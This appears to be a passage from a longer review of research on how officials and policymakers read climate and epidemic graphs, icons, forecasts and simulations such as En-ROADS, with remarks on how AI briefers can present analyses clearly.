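The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that summarises climate research for governments, presents many of its main findings as graphs. *When IPCC graphs can foster or bias understanding* (Fischer, van den Broek and colleagues, 2020) tested two of these graphs on 110 decision-makers from 54 countries. Of the decision-makers, 67 worked for ministries, environmental protection agencies or other governmental bodies, and 43 worked for non-governmental organisations. Another 33 participants were junior German diplomats.

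One graph showed how much climate change would harm health in various ways, and how much of each harm people could prevent by adapting. The other showed how often each region of the world would have extremely hot days by mid-century. Its bars in effect gave the number of years between such days, so a short bar meant frequent heat. Participants answered one question per graph, choosing from four options while the graph was still on the screen.

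| Correct answers | Health graph (higher means more harm) | Heat graph (higher means less harm) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decision-makers | 76% | 41% |
| Junior diplomats | 85% | 46% |
| Decision-makers who were completely certain | About 80% | 50% |

(The article's discussion gives 47% instead of 41% for the heat graph, which is still less than half.)

For the heat question, participants had to say which of four regions would have extreme heat most often. Higher bars meant less frequent extreme heat, but 59 of the 143 participants chose northern Europe, which had the highest bars. They apparently followed the usual rule that higher means more. The staff of environmental protection agencies also had to say where extreme heat would be rarest, and those who had made this mistake on the first question tended to choose the region with the lowest bars on the second.

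An AI could easily draw a graph with the same fault. Suppose supplier A's payment system fails every 2 months and supplier B's every 12 months. Both charts below show this.

```
Months between failures
A ####                       2
B ########################  12

Failures per year
A ########################   6
B ####                       1
```

An official who glances at the first chart may conclude that B's system fails more often. The second chart prevents this mistake, and so does the sentence "A's system fails six times a year and B's fails once."

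The decision-makers' confidence was almost unrelated to whether they had read the heat graph correctly. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.06 for that graph, compared with 0.22 for the health graph. A briefer therefore can't rely on officials to say when a graph has confused them. In an earlier study that Fischer and colleagues cite, public servants who overestimated their understanding of climate change also tended to support riskier policies.

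Only 11% of the 1,036 people invited completed the survey. Fischer and colleagues expect that those who did were more motivated and perhaps better at reading such graphs, in which case officials in general would make more mistakes. Each graph had only one question, so the percentages don't measure how well people understood the whole graph. The heat graph was also more complicated than the health graph, with an uneven scale and unclear labels, so the direction of the bars may explain only part of the gap.

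Later experiments provide better evidence about the cause, because researchers redesigned the graphs. The 690 participants came from government, research and civil society in over 50 countries, according to *Improving decision-makers' understanding of figures in IPCC reports*, a project page from the German research institute IWM. They understood graphs better when features such as the height of a bar matched their meaning, and when each graph had one main message. A single main message also made people more aware of whether they had understood. Two other changes, guiding viewers towards the right inference and matching the graph to their expectations, had no clear effect. The project page doesn't include the size of the improvements.

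Limiting each graph to one message also gives more influence to whoever chooses the message, who could leave out the example plan's rare loss.

### Graphs at a climate summit

*How Well Do COP22 Attendees Understand Graphs on Climate Change Health Impacts* (Fischer, Schütte and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier pilot study at COP22, the 2016 United Nations climate summit in Marrakesh. The researchers gave three IPCC graphs to 58 people at the summit and 82 mathematics students in Heidelberg. Only 15 of the attendees said they worked in politics, government or diplomacy. For most of the questions, people had to read off the main information from the graphs.

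The attendees' average score was 33% and the students' was 38%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The students' confidence was weakly related to their accuracy (a correlation of 0.29), but the attendees' showed no such relationship. On average, attendees were overconfident by 14 percentage points and students by 4.

The hardest graph showed which health measures gave the best value for money. Its horizontal axis ran backwards, with the best value on the left, and used a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances represent equal ratios instead of equal amounts. When asked which of two measures was better value, 26% of attendees and 15% of students answered correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Only 2% of attendees could also say roughly how much better it was.

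Attendees did much worse than the students on two numeracy questions, but about as well on the graphs. Their knowledge of climate change may have made up for weaker numeracy, or the graphs may have been too confusing for numeracy to help much. An office therefore shouldn't assume that an official who knows her subject can read any chart about it.

One of the three graphs was apparently the health graph from the 2020 study. Half of the attendees answered the question about it correctly, compared with 76% of the decision-makers in 2020. Neither sample was random, so it is hard to say which percentage is closer to the rate among officials in general.

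### Icons and scores

The UK's What Works Centres summarise evidence about policies on subjects such as education, crime and homelessness. Their websites often use icons to show how well a policy works and how good the evidence is. *Communicating evidence in icons and summary formats for policymakers* (Brick and Freeman, 2021) tested these icons on 452 people from the centres' mailing lists and 252 members of the public. Of the mailing-list group, 12% described themselves as policymakers, 39% as practitioners who carry out policy and 22% as academics.

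| Icons | Correct, centres' users | Correct, public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five for how well a policy works | 24–63% | 21–49% |
| Three in use for quality of evidence | 9–14% | 1–8% |
| A microscope for quality of evidence (not in use) | 63% | 58% |

People most often took one evidence-quality icon, which looked like a lock, to mean "data security". Brick and Freeman showed the icons without labels or context, so visitors to the actual websites would probably understand them better. The test still helps in choosing between icons, since the microscope needed much less explanation than the others.

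Another question showed participants a summary in words and numbers that rated a policy as "Effectiveness: 67%". The centre's experts had combined effectiveness, certainty and harms into this single score, but the most common interpretation was that the policy works 67 times out of 100. Only 6% of the centres' users and 5% of the public chose the correct answer from five options, far below the 20% expected from guessing.

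An AI could cause the same confusion by giving the example plan a score of 90%. An official might take this as the chance of saving money, the AI's confidence in its analysis or an overall mark for the plan. A sentence such as "In nine of ten runs of the model, the plan saves 20 million" is much harder to misread, and the writer can give the loss in the next sentence.

The centres' users were older and better educated than the public, but they found much the same icons easy or hard. This is some evidence that an office could find the worst faults in a display by testing it on members of the public, who are much easier to recruit than ministers. At least 2% of the people who opened the newsletters clicked on the survey, and about half of the centres' users gave up before the end, so the results may not represent all users.

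### Forecasts that officials discount

An official can understand a forecast and still give it little weight. For *COP21 Climate Negotiators' Responses to Climate Model Forecasts* (2017), Bosetti, Weber and colleagues studied this by interviewing 217 policymakers from more than 100 countries at the 2015 Paris climate summit. Over half were climate negotiators, including eight heads of delegations.

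The interviewers asked each person how likely various amounts of global warming were by 2100. They then showed each person climate models' forecasts in one of three formats, chosen at random and similar to those in IPCC reports, and recorded how the person's expectations changed. Policymakers gave the forecasts less weight than their own earlier beliefs. Their expectations moved further towards the forecasts when they saw the individual models' estimates as well as the overall statistical range.

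Discounting an analysis can change a decision. Suppose an official believes the example plan has a 2% chance of losing 100 million, and the analysis puts the chance at 10%. If she gives the analysis a quarter of the weight and her own belief three quarters, her new estimate is 4% (0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 10). At 4%, the plan has an average gain of 15.2 million, compared with 8 million at 10%. She could answer every question about the briefing correctly and still approve the plan because of the larger gain.

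Her caution may be justified. She may know something the analyst doesn't, and an official who always adopted an AI's figures could not correct them. But the briefer needs to know that she disagrees, and a comprehension test won't show this. The briefer could ask for her own estimate before and after the briefing, as the interviewers did in Paris, and discuss any large difference that remains between her estimate and the AI's.

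Individual estimates may have persuaded the policymakers by showing that several models pointed in a similar direction, but such agreement is good evidence only if the models are reasonably independent.

Bosetti and colleagues repeated the experiment with European MBA students, who began with beliefs similar to the policymakers' but moved closer to the forecasts. The format had no effect on the students, so testing only them would not have revealed which format worked best for policymakers. This weakens the case for testing presentations only on the public, although a display that confuses students will probably confuse some officials too.

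### The En-ROADS workshops

The largest study of leaders using a simulation is about En-ROADS, the climate model mentioned earlier, in which users choose policies such as a carbon tax and see how much warming results. *Interactive simulation with En-ROADS spurs climate action among decision-makers* (Rooney-Varga, Cheney and colleagues, 2026) covers 949 participants in 37 events. The participants included members of Congress, mayors, senior executives and non-profit leaders, according to UMass Lowell, which led the research.

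Some events were workshops where people built climate scenarios together. Others were role-plays of a United Nations climate conference, with delegations representing governments, fossil fuel companies, clean technology, finance or farming and forestry. About 290 people completed matching surveys before and after their event, and the researchers interviewed 42.

After the events, participants were significantly better at telling which climate policies have a large effect and which have a small one.

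| Effect on emissions, according to the study | Policies |
| --- | --- |
| Large | Carbon pricing, cutting methane and other gases besides carbon dioxide, more efficient buildings |
| Small in the near term | Planting forests, storing carbon in soil, removing carbon dioxide with technology |

This is useful for leaders to learn, because some policies with small effects are popular. Participants also said that climate change mattered more to them personally and that they felt more able to act on it. Results were similar online and in person. Most of those interviewed said they had taken action or planned to, for example by introducing a carbon price inside their company.

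However, Rooney-Varga and colleagues report no comparison group, so participants might have learned as much from a good lecture or a two-page memo.

Only about 31% of the 949 participants completed both surveys, and they may have learned more than the others. If they improved by 20 percentage points on average and everyone else learned nothing, the average improvement among all participants would be only about 6 points. This assumption is extreme, but it shows how much the missing surveys could change the average.

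Climate Interactive, a non-profit organisation, and MIT's business school created the En-ROADS simulator, and people from both co-wrote the study evaluating it. They know the tool best and may have designed better questions than an outsider would, but they have an interest in its success. An independent team could repeat the study with a comparison group.

If the surveys score answers against En-ROADS's own predictions, such as that forest planting is a weak policy, a high score shows that people have learned what the model predicts, but not that they could catch an error in it.

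### What the simulator did and what the workshop did

Besides moving the simulator's sliders, participants in these events followed a facilitator's guidance and argued about policies with other leaders, and some had to defend the interests of a delegation. Those interviewed said that the interactive features made the climate and energy systems easier to grasp than other ways of learning did, and that working on scenarios together made them feel that joint action could succeed. These reports suggest that the simulator helped people to understand and the group helped to motivate them, but people can't easily tell which part of an event taught them something.

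The group discussion may have taught participants a lot. If someone proposes planting a trillion trees, the facilitator moves the slider, the forecast temperature barely changes, and someone asks why. The facilitator might explain that trees take decades to grow. An official using the simulation alone might never try that slider, and if she did, she would see the small change without hearing the explanation. In the controlled experiments on interactive graphics, people who explored freely without a guide generally learned little.

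In *Designing for impact*, the developers, Kapmeier, Jones and Sterman (2026), hypothesise that a rigorous, transparent model and a usable interface lead to learning and action through a facilitated, interactive experience. They leave this for future research to test. Randomly assigning leaders to the full workshop or one of the alternatives below would help to do so.

| Alternative to the full workshop | What the comparison would show |
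| --- | --- |
| The same facilitator and discussion, with printed results for ten scenarios | How much the live simulator adds |
| The simulator alone, for the same length of time | How much the facilitator and the group add |
| A two-page briefing that ranks the policies and gives reasons | Whether the workshop teaches enough to justify the extra time |

A fair test would also include policies that neither the facilitator nor the briefing had mentioned. Leaders who understood how the energy system works should judge these better than leaders who only memorised a ranking.

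Until someone runs such a test, the results support giving leaders a guided workshop, but not sending them a link to a simulator. An AI might be able to do some of the facilitator's work by suggesting settings and explaining the simulator's output, but it could not replace the other leaders in the room, whose support an official may need to carry out a plan.

### Politicians' public posts

*The Effect of Interactive Climate Policy Simulation with En-ROADS* looked at behaviour instead of survey answers. It compared the Twitter posts of 140 policymakers who had used the simulator with those of 447 who had not, almost 1.7 million posts in all. Software identified posts about the urgency and scale of climate change and posts about policies with large effects. Simulator use was associated with significantly more posts of both kinds.

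Policymakers who chose to take part tended to post more about climate change anyway, so a simple comparison between the groups would exaggerate the simulator's effect. The researchers therefore allowed for each policymaker's usual habits and for months in which everyone posted more. The increase in posts about urgency and scale remained.

This makes the result more convincing than one from a simple comparison, but another change around the same time could still explain it. Suppose a senator joins a committee on energy in March, attends an En-ROADS session in April and posts about climate change all summer. Joining the committee might have led her both to attend the session and to write the posts. Comparing her with her own past doesn't rule this out, because she wasn't on the committee before.

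Posting about a subject also requires little understanding of it, and staff may write the posts. Posts about effective policies are better evidence of learning, but they could still repeat a slogan from the workshop. A better test would check whether the policymakers' bills and votes shifted towards the policies with large effects.

### What people wanted during the pandemic

Interviews and surveys can show which formats officials find useful, but not whether they understood what they were shown. For *Visual preferences for communicating modelling*, Hadley, Rich and colleagues (2025) interviewed 27 people who had produced or used models of COVID-19 in 12 countries and Hong Kong. Only 12 were policymakers or scientific advisers and the other 15 were modellers, so many of the reported preferences are modellers' impressions of what worked.

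Almost everyone wanted simple graphs. They also valued having the same layout every week and seeing scenarios side by side, such as what would happen with and without a restriction. Some of the other features they found helpful could have drawbacks.

| What some interviewees found helpful | Possible benefit | Possible drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A horizontal line at the number of intensive-care beds | Shows when a trend becomes a crisis | May make the limit look more exact than it is |
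| The same vertical axis on every graph | Makes regions or scenarios easy to compare | May hide a change in a small region |
| A single best estimate | Answers "are we going up or down?" | Hides how wrong the estimate could be |
| Ten to 15 possible curves | Shows that the future is uncertain | Viewers may attach too much importance to one curve |

The last two rows conflict, and modellers in different countries made different choices. Some refused to show a middle estimate because officials focused too much on it, and New Zealand's team drew several possible curves instead. In South Korea, officials found multiple estimates hard to interpret, so the modellers switched to a best estimate. Without a test of what each group of officials understood, it isn't clear which team was right. The better choice may also have depended on whether officials were deciding what to do that week or planning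 for the worst case.

Interviewees in Uganda and the UK reported that officials understood "doubling time" more easily than the reproduction number, the average number of people whom each patient infects. The reproduction number alone doesn't show how fast cases will grow, because that also depends on the time between infections. In a simplified example, if each patient infects 1.5 others after 5 days, cases double in about 8.5 days (5 × ln 2 ÷ ln 1.5). If the infections happen after 10 days, cases double in about 17 days. A hospital with 700 beds and 175 patients would fill after two doublings, which would take about 17 days in the first case and 34 in the second.

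Opinions of interactive graphics varied. They were well received in Kenya early in the pandemic, but a South Korean adviser thought a simple curve of past and predicted cases was more important than dashboards and heatmaps. One interviewee worried that colourful moving maps make it "very hard for people not to believe they are true."

Officials also had to explain the results to others, a step that Hadley and colleagues call re-translation. An adviser might see a model and brief a minister, who then explains it to the cabinet. A good sentence can be repeated intact at each step, but an insight from half an hour with a simulation may be lost because the minister and cabinet haven't used it. An office could test this by asking an official to explain a plan to a colleague, then giving the colleague the comprehension test.

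*Visualizing epidemiological models for policy* (Hadley, Holliman and colleagues, 2026) reports that static graphs are still the main way modellers communicate with policymakers. Hadley and colleagues argue that interactive models could give public health specialists a practical feel for how an epidemic responds, much as a flight simulator does for pilots. They are less hopeful about senior decision-makers with broad responsibilities, and warn that free exploration can make it harder for a group to agree on what a model shows. They did not run an experiment to test these claims. The comparison with pilots also has a weakness, because engineers can check a flight simulator against a real aircraft many times, while a new disease may behave unlike any earlier one.

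### Simpler scenarios with more detail

Climate scenarios describe possible futures based on assumptions about things like population, energy and policy. Pedersen, Gomes and colleagues (2025), in *Science-policy*, surveyed the officials who coordinate their countries' work on the United Nations climate convention. Of the 278 they contacted, 57 replied and 40 completed the survey. Most had experience as negotiators and in making national policy.

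Among participants, 77% favoured simpler communication of scenarios. But 25 of the 57 also asked for more detail, such as the costs of particular policies or results for their own country. These requests are compatible if officials want plain language about the details that affect their decisions. For example, a finance ministry may have little use for a table of global emissions but need to know what replacing gas boilers would cost in its own country.

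Complexity can also determine which analysis a country uses. One European official said their country had based its carbon-neutral plans on scenarios from 2000 because the data for the newer ones were too complex. An AI that turns complicated data into a usable tool could help in such cases, provided someone checks the result.

The survey did not test whether the officials understood the scenarios. Pedersen and colleagues counted 32 of 44 respondents as highly familiar with them, but 18 of those 32 said only that they had seen scenarios and knew a little about the variables. Given how overconfident officials were about the IPCC's heat graph, these self-ratings are weak evidence of knowledge.

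Climate Interactive's *2025 Impact Report* turns the 77% into a stronger claim, citing the survey for the statement that 77% of policymakers say global climate scenarios are "too complex". Someone can want simpler communication without thinking the scenarios are too complex, and 57 climate officials don't represent all policymakers. The stronger claim favours Climate Interactive, which makes accessible climate simulators. AI models add similarly broad conclusions when they summarise research.

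Satisfaction surveys have a related problem. In the test of the two IPCC graphs, decision-makers who felt more certain of their answers were more satisfied with the graphs (a correlation of 0.24). An office that keeps its most popular displays may therefore be choosing the ones that make people feel confident. Two factual questions on each feedback form would help to show whether this is happening.

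### An AI evidence tool in UK departments

Nesta, a British charity, has tested an AI tool called Policy Atlas on officials' real work. The tool finds and summarises evidence about policies from around the world. *What are the most impactful use cases for AI in policymaking?* (Policy Atlas and Kanders, 2026) describes pilots that have involved 40 people in the health department and ten in the Cabinet Office, along with interviews with current and former officials.

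Officials mostly wanted a quick, defensible overview of the main findings, the options and the important uncertainties. They also wanted text and tables they could put straight into a briefing, a formal submission to a minister or a set of slides. This suggests that a simulation would have to fit into a system that relies on documents. It does not show that officials would reject simulations, because the tool produced summaries and evidence tables, and people tend to suggest improvements to what they have in front of them.

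One user in the health department said the tool had saved a great deal of time in finding evidence, but that understanding and weighing it took as long as before. Leaving that work to the official is sensible if she still has time for it. If her manager shortens the deadline because searching is faster, she may have to skip weighing the evidence.

The charity that makes the tool also ran the pilots, and the published results are users' opinions. Nobody tested what the officials understood or planted errors to see whether they would notice. Both tests would be easy to add, since the pilots already have real users and real questions.
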